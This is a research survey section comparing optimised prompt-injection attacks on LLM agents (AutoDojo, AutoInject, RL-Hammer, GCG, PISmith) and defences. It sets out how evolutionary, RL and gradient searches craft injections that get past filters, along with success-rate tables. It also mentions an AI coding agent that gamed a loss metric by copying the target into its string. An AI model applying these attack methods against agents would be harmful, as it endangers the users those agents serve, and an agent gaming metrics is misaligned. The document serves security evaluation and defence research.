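*AutoDojo* (June 2026) assumes that the attacker knows much less. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user has asked, and sees only how many times an injection worked. For example, an attacker who redirects payments to his own account can count the payments that arrive.

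The paper describes its method as "in effect, an evolutionary search". The population is a leaderboard of injections that starts with existing ones, including AgentDojo's template attack and texts from RL-Hammer. In each round, a language model called the optimizer reads the leaderboard and writes down why some entries worked and others didn't, including a guess at the kind of defence. It then writes one new injection by revising a leading entry, combining two, or trying a different style. If its attempts have stopped improving, the program makes it change approach.

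The program tests the new injection on every user request in a set C that leads an agent to read the same planted text, and adds up the successes:

S(x) = Σ over c in C of 1[the agent carries out the injected task in case c]

The term in brackets is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 16 different requests bring agents to the ferry page and "marigold" ends up in five calendars, the injection scores 5. Each result is still yes or no, but the total can distinguish an injection that works for five requests from one that works for a single request. The search ends after only six rounds and returns the best new injection.

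The tests covered 389 AgentDojo cases, ten defences and five target models. Results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five, include these:

| Defence | What it does | Template attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
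| DRIFT | Checks the agent's actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Checks where the values in each tool call came from | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo did worse than the template when there was no defence, and the same happened on two of the other four models. This is partly because the search must return a new text, even if one of the texts it started from was better. A real attacker would use the better one. The template's blunt commands also work well when nothing filters them out.

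The gains against filters were smaller on other models. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo reached 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the template scored zero on all three.

Success also depended on how fully the user had specified the task. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. In the latter cases, a planted request can look like the content the agent was sent to find. However, the 54.2% comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks, and one of the three task sets in AgentDyn, the newer benchmark, did not show this pattern.

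Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the overall success rate rose only a little with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the success therefore came from the starting texts and the optimizer's first revisions. Two other optimizers, both DeepSeek models, reached 26.2% and 24.9%, but the paper reports single runs, so the ranking of the three optimizers could change if the experiment were repeated.

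The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when the optimizer also received the reason for each failure and PIGuard's internal scores. It had started writing texts that got past the filter but no longer made the agent act.

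## Which search method succeeds most often, and how reliable are the comparisons?

*Learning to Inject* compared methods on two small open-weight models. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search did about equally well, and both beat GCG. On a harder target, reinforcement learning did much better than the others. But the methods ran with very different budgets, and the GCG figures may use a different definition of success.

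### What counts as success

Suppose the ferry page contains a request to print "marigold", and the assistant replies that the ferry runs every hour and that the page also includes a request to print "marigold". The assistant has responded correctly, but a program that searches the response for the keyword will record a successful attack.

*OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025), a toolkit for testing optimised injections, counts a case as a success if the response contains "sql injection", the phrase the payload asks the model to print. It attacks each case five times, at a setting that lets the model's response vary. If one hit in five is enough, as the paper's description suggests, the scores will be much higher than those for single attempts. With independent attempts, an injection that works 10% of the time would score 41%, and one that works 20% of the time would score 67%.

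A keyword can't show whether an attack succeeded when the attacker's goal has no fixed wording, such as working an advertisement into an answer. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing attacks and defences, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) use a judge model to assess whether the response completes the injected task. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found 98 correct. When there was no attack, the judge still classified about 1% of responses as completing an injected task, because some of the users' tasks resemble the injected ones.

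A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may do worse when a search is optimising against it, since the search can find text that fools the judge instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues warned about this and checked all their successful attacks by hand. A judge can also count unfinished attacks as successes. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, scoring TAP by its own judge's verdicts would have nearly doubled its success rate.

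Geng and colleagues report a separate score for whether the model still completes the user's task. On a set of question-answering tasks, with no defence and no trigger around the payload, Qwen3-4B completed the injected task in 86% of cases and the user's task in 56%. These add up to more than 100%, so the model must have done both in some cases. If each verdict is a simple yes or no, the same responses could produce any of these scores:

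| Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model completes the injected task | 86% |
| It completes the injected task and the user's task | 42–56% |
| It completes the injected task and not the user's task | 30–44% |

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would care about the second row. The third is closest to what Neural Exec calls perfect execution.

The number of attempts also matters for the user's task. *Learning to Inject* reports that an agent using GPT-5-nano completed 80% of user tasks without an attack and 90% under attack. The paper credits AutoInject's reward, which partly depends on completing the user's task, but extra tries probably account for some of the improvement. The 80% comes from a single run of each task, whereas under attack the agent had up to 260 runs per case, and one good run was apparently enough. The attack succeeded in only 11.5% of cases,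 so at least 79 of the 90 percentage points come from cases where no injection ever worked.

### Strings that work only on their training cases

A search can also look better than it is if the researchers score its strings on the cases it trained on. Pan and colleagues ran seven optimisers on eight datasets, with five training examples for most of them. They measured success on the training examples and then on up to 400 new ones per dataset. These are simple averages over the eight datasets:

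| Method | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 80% | 43% |
| GCG | 76% | 37% |
| GBDA | 61% | 1% |
| PEZ | 59% | 0% |
| PAIR | 49% | under 0.1% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 0.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 45% | 3% |

PEZ, a gradient method that optimises continuous embeddings, succeeded on more than half of the training examples and on none of the new ones. Some of the drop may be due to a difference in models, because Pan and colleagues tested the new examples on SecAlign, a hardened model, and don't state which model produced the training scores.

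UAT, a gradient method from 2019, beat GCG on six of the eight datasets. But on a legal dataset GCG scored 48% and UAT 5%, so testing on that dataset alone would make UAT look ineffective.

### AutoInject, evolutionary search and GCG on small models

*Learning to Inject* tested attacks on 80 AgentDojo cases, which combine five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of the four environments. An attack succeeded only if AgentDojo's code confirmed that it had produced the attacker's intended action.

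| Method | Qwen3-4B | 95% interval | Gemma3-4B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.2% | 6–20% | 6.7% | 3–14% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 15–33% | 20.2% | 13–30% |
| Random mutation | 30.0% | 21–41% | 26.3% | 18–37% |
| TAP | 36.6% | 27–47% | – | – |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 30–51% | 35.0% | 25–46% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 32–53% | 35.0% | 25–46% |

Random mutation takes the best suffix so far, replaces 30% of its tokens at random, and keeps the result if it scores better. It uses the same scoring as AutoInject but doesn't train an attacker model.

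The intervals are Wilson intervals, which give a range of true success rates that would fit the observed result reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n cases, the limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. AutoInject's 42.5% on Qwen3-4B is 34 successes in 80 cases. Putting these into the formula gives 42.8% plus or minus 10.6 points, or about 32% to 53%. The paper prints no interval for evolutionary search, but 40% is 32 successes, which gives about 30% to 51%.

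AutoInject succeeded on two more cases than evolutionary search on Qwen3-4B, and the two methods tied on Gemma3-4B. Both methods ran on the same 80 cases, so the cases where only one succeeded are the most informative. If, for example, both succeeded on 25 Qwen3-4B cases, AutoInject alone on 9 and evolutionary search alone on 7, 16 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 80% of the time.

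The intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The formula treats the 80 cases as independent, but they share 20 user tasks and 16 attacker goals, so one unusually easy goal can add five successes. The intervals also don't account for variation between runs of the search, and the paper's settings list a single random seed.

AutoInject also had the advantage of being tuned for these two models. Its usual settings didn't train stably against them, so the researchers changed several, including the KL penalty, which they made much weaker. They left the evolutionary search untuned, as Nasr and colleagues had done.

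GCG's lower score is harder to interpret. The figures for GCG and TAP come from Hofer and colleagues' experiments, not from new runs, and neither matches a whole number of cases. GCG's 23.0% falls between 18 successes in 80 (22.5%) and 19 (23.75%), so it is probably an average over repeated attempts. AutoInject's score, by contrast, counts a case as a success if any of its 260 queries succeeds. This difference in scoring could have a large effect. In one of Hofer and colleagues' side experiments with GCG, about 13% of attempts succeeded, but about 35% of tasks had at least one success. The table's intervals for GCG don't account for this because they treat its score as 80 single results.

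### The larger gap on GPT-5-nano

On AgentDojo's 144 banking cases with GPT-5-nano as the target, AutoInject had a success rate of 36.57% (Wilson interval about 29% to 45%) and evolutionary search had 13.9% (about 9% to 20%). The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, the evolutionary search in this test was a reimplementation, because Nasr and colleagues hadn't released their code. It had a budget of 260 queries instead of 800 and had no access to the target's responses. Its mutator had 1.5 billion weights, the same size as AutoInject's attacker model, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Matching the models and budgets is a fair way to compare two algorithms, but it removes the strong mutator that the original search relied on.

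The reimplementation did no better than much simpler methods. Random mutation scored 16.0% on the same cases, and sampling from the untrained attacker model scored 17.36%. The evolutionary search therefore seems to have gained nothing from keeping a population, perhaps because such a small mutator learns little from past attempts. Training a small attacker model worked better in this test than showing it examples. The test is weak evidence of how AutoInject would compare with the original search, which succeeded in 75% of a different set of cases on GPT-5 Mini.

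A cleaner comparison in *Learning to Inject* sets AutoInject against random mutation, with the same score and the same query budget. Five of the target models ran on all 949 AgentDojo cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 144 banking cases:

| Target | Random mutation | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.0% | 58.0% |
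| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.8% | 11.5% |

AutoInject did better than random mutation on every model, but the lead is often small, and on GPT-4.1-nano the two intervals overlap. The 24-point lead on Gemini 2.5 Flash may be unreliable because the paper gives the same random mutation score, 34.04%, for both Gemini models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. GPT-5-nano provides better evidence that a trained attacker model helps on harder targets, since AutoInject more than doubled random mutation's success rate there.

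### Why the budgets aren't comparable

By the counts that the papers report, GCG looks about a thousand times as expensive as AutoInject:

| Method | Budget | One unit of the budget | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 256,000 tests | One pass of the model to score a known target sequence | One string |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 queries | A complete run of the agent | One string for one case |
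| RL-Hammer | 3,900 queries | A complete run of the agent | An attacker model for many cases |

GCG's tests take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything and the program can process many candidates together. An AutoInject query can take several rounds of generation, because the agent reads the user's request, calls tools, reads what they return and writes a response. AutoInject also calls a second language model to compare suffixes, and the 260 doesn't include those calls.

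The difference largely disappears when measured in hours. Hofer and colleagues' GCG runs and AutoInject's 260 queries each took about an hour and a half per case, although AutoInject used an older card and spent most of the time waiting for the target model to respond. The reimplemented evolutionary search takes one and a half to two hours.

RL-Hammer's budget of 3,900 queries covers training on 114 banking tasks, and new tasks need no further training. AutoInject would reach that number after 15 cases, and could use up to 20,800 queries on all 80 cases in the comparison above. RL-Hammer therefore needs fewer queries than AutoInject when an attacker has many goals, but more when the attacker has only one.

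RL-Hammer is also fairly weak when limited to 3,900 queries, or about 34 per training task. Wen and colleagues' settings for InjecAgent involve about 99,000 passages. In one test, *Learning to Inject* optimised strings against GPT-5-nano and then tried them on GPT-4o-mini, where AutoInject's strings succeeded 45.0% of the time and RL-Hammer's 22.9%. However, the researchers had picked AutoInject's five source cases for their high success rates. The gap might be smaller if RL-Hammer were trained for longer and AutoInject's strings were chosen at random.

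Gradient methods can be compared by the number of arithmetic operations they use. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of weights in the model, and computing a gradient adds about 4N more. For a model with 7 billion weights, 10¹⁷ operations allow about 286,000 forward passes over a 25-token input, which is roughly a standard GCG run. If the input is an agent's prompt of 5,000 tokens, the same number of operations allows only about 1,400 passes. A method that tests thousands of candidates per string may therefore be practical on short prompts but require far too much computation on long ones.

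The attacker's access determines which budget matters. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run 256,000 tests in private and pays only for the computing. An attacker querying a commercial agent risks losing the account, so a method that needs 260 queries has an advantage even if each one is slow.

### Are gradient attacks unreliable?

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They argue that the space of possible prompts is vast and discrete, and that a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They also say that existing automated attacks are slow, expensive and need extensive tuning.

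Their own experiments don't test this judgement directly, because they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence instead of running every method on every defence. They do report both kinds of attack against RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, where the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%.

On a selected set of scenarios, an evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part, so this doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the search.

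Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, give a more favourable picture of gradient methods. They had an AI system write the search algorithm rather than the attacks themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, received the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods and a script that scores any new method under a fixed compute budget. It then worked in a loop, using the results so far to write and run a new optimiser. In the main run it did this 100 times, moving between three models.

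The task was to find 15 tokens that make a model print a random sequence of 10 tokens. Nothing else was in the prompt. With a meaningful target, a search could benefit from the target's meaning, but a random one gives it no such help, so the score depends more on the quality of the optimiser. Here is the average loss on targets that the agent hadn't seen, for a few of the methods (lower is better):

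| Optimiser | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 2.57 | 8.62 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| Agent's version 82 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

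I-GCG is a later variant of GCG. A "tuned" method uses settings that Optuna, a search program, found in 100 trials. ADC lets each position hold a mixture of tokens, improves the mixtures with gradients, and gradually forces each one towards a single token.

Version 82 combines two variants of ADC with a technique from another method that rescales the gradient in some of the model's layers. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm in it; the agent had mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. The agent did much worse when it started with GCG alone, reaching a best training loss of 2.12 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library.

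No optimiser was best on every model. Version 82 tied with another of the agent's versions for the lowest average loss, but both tuned and plain GCG beat it on Llama-2-7B. ADC with its published settings was best on Gemma-2-2B, even though its average loss over the five models was slightly worse than GCG's. Losses also varied a good deal between targets, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

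A low loss can also be misleading. When the researchers tried other AI systems as the agent, GPT-5.5 produced the method with the lowest loss, 0.04 on unseen targets. This method simply put the target into the starting string, which was possible because the target was shorter than the string it was allowed to write. The researchers left it out of the main comparison. In a separate jailbreaking experiment, a method called TAO had the lowest loss on the request used for development, but succeeded on only 30% of 40 new requests. The agent's best method had a higher loss on the development request but succeeded on 80% of the new ones.

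These results contradict Nasr and colleagues less than they seem to. Tuning alone cut GCG's average loss by about a quarter, which supports the complaint that gradient attacks need careful tuning. A weak result from GCG with its published settings is therefore poor evidence about gradient methods in general. *Claudini* didn't include AutoInject, RL-Hammer or any search in which a language model writes the text, so its ranking can't show whether a well-tuned gradient method would beat them. The best of the agent's methods carried over to prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign without further development.

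### How much the task explains

How much the gradient helps seems to depend on the task. In *Claudini*'s tests, methods that didn't use gradients did badly. The genetic algorithm from *Open Sesame!* had an average loss of 10.51 and a random search 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG. But when Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random tokens, their attacks on an agent did no worse.

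Random testing may have worked in the agent study because the string surrounded an ordinary instruction telling the agent what to do. The instruction accounted for most of the effect, and many different strings might have strengthened it enough to succeed, so random testing could find one. Almost no string makes a model print ten random tokens, so a search for one needs much better guidance. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also used different models, prompts and measures of success.

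Different tasks could also explain why Pan and colleagues found UAT slightly better than GCG on average, while *Claudini* found UAT worse on all five models. Pan and colleagues tested whether a string still worked on new questions. *Claudini* ran a new search for every target, so each string only had to work on its own target. An optimiser that reaches a lower loss on one case won't necessarily find a string that works on others.

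Access also limits the comparison, because gradient methods need a model's weights and can't run directly on GPT-5-nano or Gemini, where AutoInject showed its largest leads over random mutation. All the methods can run on open-weight models, but the GCG scores that AutoInject beat came from another study, without the kind of tuning that *Claudini* found so useful.

### Changing only the optimiser

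The best test of Universal or Neural Exec would keep the objective and training cases fixed and replace only the search method. Liu and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared Universal with plain GCG. *Claudini* offers a rough check on their use of momentum, because one of its 33 methods, MAC, also adds momentum to GCG. With its published settings, MAC had a lower loss than GCG on four of the five models. After tuning, it again had a lower loss on four of the five, but this time the exception was Llama-2-7B, the base of the chat model Liu and colleagues used.

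Pan and colleagues come closest to testing Universal's static objective with a wider range of optimisers. They used seven, all searching for a string that makes the model print one fixed phrase. But they appear to have trained each string on a single example, whereas Universal trains on several, and this could change how the optimisers rank.

None of these comparisons tests Neural Exec's objective with another optimiser. A simple test, suggested by Hofer and colleagues' experiment, would keep the same changing payloads and prompts but draw the replacement tokens at random. If the resulting triggers still worked on new payloads, Neural Exec's success would owe more to its objective and varied training material than to its gradients.

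## How does success vary with model family and size?

Injection success rates vary widely between models, but the published results don't show that larger models are consistently harder or easier to attack. In the closest comparison within one family, a plain injected request succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 85% on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Training seems to matter more than size. Attack strength matters too, since a 50-point gap between two models under a weak search can shrink to 5 points under a strong one.

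Models in a results table tend to differ in four ways at once. They come from different families, whose developers used different designs and training data. They have different numbers of weights. Only some have had safety training against injections. Each family also marks conversation turns in its own chat format, so a string that imitates one model's tags may have little effect on another model. Isolating the effect of one difference requires holding the other three fixed, along with the attack, its budget and the test cases, and none of the comparisons below does all of this.

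### Neural Exec's four models

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues averaged a 91% success rate across Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. The rate was about 95% on Llama-3-8B, so the other three averaged about 90%. Mixtral has 47 billion weights and the others have 7 or 8 billion, so its extra size can't have protected it much.

The models differed more in how they responded to hand-written triggers. OpenChat-3.5 resisted all 12 unusually well. Its optimised trigger succeeded six times as often as the best of them, a 500% improvement. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the best hand-written trigger worked at most about 17% of the time. Anyone who had tested OpenChat only with known triggers would have thought it fairly safe.

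OpenChat's resistance probably comes from its fine-tuning and chat format. Size doesn't explain it, because OpenChat has as many weights as Mistral-7B. The two models also share much of their early training, since OpenChat's developers fine-tuned it from one of Mistral's base models. Each hand-written trigger was the same text for every model, whereas the search could adapt to each model's chat format by imitating its tags.

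Pasquini and colleagues also wrote a trigger by hand that included an imitation of Mistral's opening instruction tag. This trigger did about as well as the optimised ones on the two Mistral models. OpenChat may therefore have resisted the older triggers partly because nobody had written them for its format, although the paper doesn't test this.

### AutoInject on production models

*Learning to Inject* tested newer models, which companies offer through paid services. This table compares AutoInject with the most successful of six hand-written templates on each model, and shows how many user tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

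| Target | User tasks completed | Best template | AutoInject | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 23.60% | 58.00% | 55–61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 22.87% | 50.37% | 47–54% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 39% | 20.48% | 47.97% | 45–51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 8.01% | 39.62% | 37–43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 75% | 5.69% | 12.59% | 8–19% |
| GPT-5-nano | 80% | 1.60% | 11.49% | 10–14% |

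These six models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and the newest, GPT-5-nano, came out in August 2025. All three companies have since released newer generations, which may respond differently. For example, PISmith and RL-Hammer both had a zero success rate on AgentDyn against two OpenAI models from 2026 until the researchers first trained the attacker on a series of easier targets.

The nearly equal rates in the bottom two rows aren't directly comparable, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested only on the banking cases, which are much easier to attack than the rest. On those cases, AutoInject succeeded 36.57% of the time against GPT-5-nano and 97.69% against GPT-4.1-nano. If the full results include the same banking runs, the success rates on the other 805 cases were about 7% and 39%.

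On the banking cases alone, Claude's rate was about a third of GPT-5-nano's. But the researchers reached Claude through OpenRouter, a service that also applied Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails filter. The 12.59% therefore reflects the model and the filter together, and the paper suggests that the filter probably lowered it.

In a side experiment on the banking cases, again with the filter, random mutation succeeded 89.6% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 56.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16.0% on GPT-5-nano and 7.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest target for AutoInject on the full benchmark but considerably harder than GPT-4o-mini here, so a model's ranking evidently depends on the tasks and the attack.

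OpenChat resisted templates but was still easy to attack with a search. AutoInject's success rates, by contrast, put the six models in exactly the same order as the best template does, partly because AutoInject adds its suffix to one of these templates. However, the template scores were a poor guide to the size of the risk. AutoInject raised the success rate about twofold on GPT-4o-mini and sevenfold on GPT-5-nano, helped by having up to 260 attempts at each case. A low template score may suggest that a model is safer than others, but it doesn't show that a search will usually fail.

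The two agents that completed the most user tasks also had the lowest attack success rates. But more capable models were not always safer. AutoInject succeeded against GPT-4o-mini half the time, even though that model completed nearly as many user tasks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model's behaviour can also determine whether it appears in such a table. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke AgentDojo's automated runs because they require the agent to act immediately. Asking first may well protect users, but these runs can't measure that benefit.

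### Different families at about the same size

Comparing models of similar size removes one of the four causes. Pan and colleagues tested GCG strings on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using eight question-answering datasets. These are simple averages over the eight, with two of the datasets shown separately:

| Model | Average | SciQ (science) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
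|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 95% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68% | 95% | 15% |

The three models were equally vulnerable on the science questions, but Qwen2 and Vicuna differed by 83 points on the general-knowledge questions. The effect of model family therefore can't be judged from either dataset alone.

The averages may also exaggerate Qwen2's weakness. Pan and colleagues describe the attacks as transferred but don't name the model on which they optimised the strings, so the strings may have suited one target better than the others. They also scored by keyword, which would penalise a model that tends to repeat parts of its input, even if it answered the user's question.

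In the *Claudini* experiments, by contrast, Qwen was the harder target. These experiments measured how well a search could force a model to print random tokens, and GCG left a much higher loss on Qwen-2.5-7B than on Llama-3-8B. They used different generations of both families, but the difference in tasks probably explains more of the contrast. Forcing a model to print ten meaningless tokens depends on how well the search can steer its probabilities. Getting it to print a phrase it has been told to print also depends on how readily it follows instructions it finds in a document, so a model could easily be hard to attack in the first way and easy in the second.

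On the 80 agent cases in *Learning to Inject*, AutoInject succeeded six more times against Qwen3-4B than against Gemma3-4B. That difference could be chance, but all six methods that the paper reports for both models, from a plain request to evolutionary search, did worse on Gemma. Although these results aren't independent, because the methods ran on the same cases, they suggest that Gemma was slightly harder to attack on these tasks. The reason could be its safety training, its chat format or something else about the family.

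### Different sizes within one family

Geng and colleagues compared ten models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. They planted a plain request for the injected task, with no trigger or optimisation.

Their separate scores for the injected task (A) and the user's task (U) again set limits on how often the model did only what the attacker wanted. That share lies between

max(0, A − U) and min(A, 1 − U)

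provided that every verdict is a simple yes or no. The last column gives this range.

| Model | Injected task completed | User's task completed | Only the injected task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 56% | 30–44% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 59% | 26–41% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | 66% | 20–34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 51% | 10–49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 67% | 9–33% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 57% | 35–43% |
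| GPT-5 | 70% | 81% | 0–19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 64% | 24–36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 65% | 18–35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 97% | 0–3% |

The two Qwen models had almost identical results, even though Qwen3-30B has more than seven times as many weights as Qwen3-4B. This pair probably comes closest to isolating the effect of size, since the models share a developer, a generation and a chat format. But Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it does slightly less computation per token than Qwen3-4B. Storing more weights therefore made almost no difference here, but a larger model that uses all its weights for each token might give different results.

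GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, by 16 points. It was also more vulnerable as an agent. Geng and colleagues attacked GPT-4o successfully 42% of the time with one of AgentDojo's standard templates, while *Learning to Inject* reports 23% for GPT-4o-mini with what appears to be the same template. Neither comparison isolates size, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini specifically to resist prompt injection. In the Gemini 3 pair, the smaller model was more vulnerable, but only by 5 points, and Google doesn't publish either model's size.

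Model size thus had a different effect in each of the three pairs. Comparing across families doesn't reveal a trend either, since Llama-3.3-70B completed the injected task as often as Qwen3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stands out far more than any of the large open-weight models. It completed the injected task in 31% of cases, but nearly always answered the user's question as well. GPT-5 also tended to add the injected content to a correct answer. That might satisfy an attacker who wants to insert an advertisement into a response, but it wouldn't satisfy one who wants to block the answer.

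One reason to expect no simple trend is that size may have two opposite effects. For an agent to carry out an attack, it has to accept the planted instruction and then perform the action correctly. If f is the share of cases in which it accepts the instruction, and c is the share of those in which it then succeeds, the attack success rate is

s = f × c

A more capable model should have a higher c, because it makes fewer mistakes in its tool calls. It may have a lower f if it better recognises that the instruction didn't come from the user, or a higher f if it is more willing to follow instructions. The result depends on which effect is larger.

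RL-Hammer's results on AgentDojo show how much this can matter. Its success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a twofold difference. The models completed 63% and 40% of direct instructions, respectively. Using these shares for c gives an f of about 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Claude, a much smaller difference. This correction is only rough, because Claude may have refused some of the direct instructions as harmful rather than being unable to complete them.

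None of these pairs tests the effect of size under an optimised attack. Such a test would have to define an equal budget carefully, because with the same number of arithmetic operations, a gradient search can test only about a tenth as many strings on a model that uses 70 billion weights as on one that uses 7 billion. The larger model might look more robust only because the search tested fewer strings. Meta-SecAlign, a hardened model, exists in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, but PISmith attacked the smaller version and AutoInject attacked the larger one, on different tasks.

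### Stronger attacks can close the gap

Yin, Geng and colleagues ran several attacks against the same two small OpenAI models on InjecAgent. OpenAI sells both models under the "nano" label but doesn't publish their sizes. These are the success rates for single attempts:

| Attack | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| TAP | 54% | 8% | 46 points |
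| Plain GRPO | 61% | 11% | 50 points |
| RL-Hammer | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| PISmith | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The plain request was too weak to distinguish the models, and PISmith was almost too strong. The large gap appeared only at intermediate attack strength. Depending on the attack, these results could suggest that GPT-5-nano is much safer than its predecessor or hardly safer at all.

On AgentDojo, where attacks are harder, PISmith's success rate was still 40 points higher against GPT-4.1-nano (64%) than against GPT-5-nano (24%). Part of this gap was due to the attacker's training, since more varied training tasks raised the rate against GPT-5-nano to 52%. Yin, Geng and colleagues didn't report results for the same extra training against GPT-4.1-nano, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

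The user's task can also matter more than the choice of model. In Geng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B with no defence, the plain request succeeded in 92% of cases on two sets of general questions and summaries, but only 10% on questions about long scientific papers. The ten models differed less on SQuAD v2, where success ranged from 31% to 92%. The researchers then used a search in which another language model rewrites the request in ten styles and revises it according to the target's response. This attack succeeded on Qwen3-4B at least 95% of the time on all 13 datasets, which suggests that the low rates on some tasks were mostly due to the use of a plain request.

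### Does more reasoning help?

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can often choose how much to allow. The reasoning could help against injections by giving the model a chance to notice that an instruction came from a web page. It could also help the attacker, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction may use the extra reasoning to work out the correct tool call, which would raise c in the formula above. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that a model might also mistake a planted passage for its own reasoning if the passage is written in the same style.

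The results so far give only indirect evidence about the effect of reasoning, because they compare different models instead of varying how much one model reasons. AutoInject succeeded far less often against GPT-5-nano, which reasons before it answers, than against GPT-4.1-nano, which doesn't. But OpenAI also added protections against prompt injection to the GPT-5 models, so the difference may have little to do with reasoning.

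Other reasoning models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro completed 83% of Geng and colleagues' plain injected requests, about as many as the version of Qwen3-4B they used, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro about as quickly as against Llama-3.3-70B, which also lacks a reasoning stage. Reasoning is not enough to make a model resistant, although these models might have done worse without it.

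A proper test would change only the reasoning limit of a single model and record how often the model accepts the planted instruction and how often it completes the action. The attacker would also need to run a new search at each limit, because a string optimised against brief reasoning might fail against longer reasoning even though a new search could find one that works.

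## Do defences hold against optimised injections?

Most published defences fail once an attacker searches for text that gets past them, even if they stop nearly all known injections. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks, and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers for most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. Designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text are more promising, because they don't rely on the model to recognise an attack, but they limit what the agent can do.

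The original evaluations were mostly static, meaning that they replayed a fixed set of injections or ran a generic search that ignored the defence. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power, so a defence must withstand the best string anyone could find.

These are Nasr and colleagues' results for the ten prompt injection defences. The tests used different benchmarks and attacks, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

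| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text with special tokens | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data distracts a model from a secret task | Every case |
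| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76–95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case |
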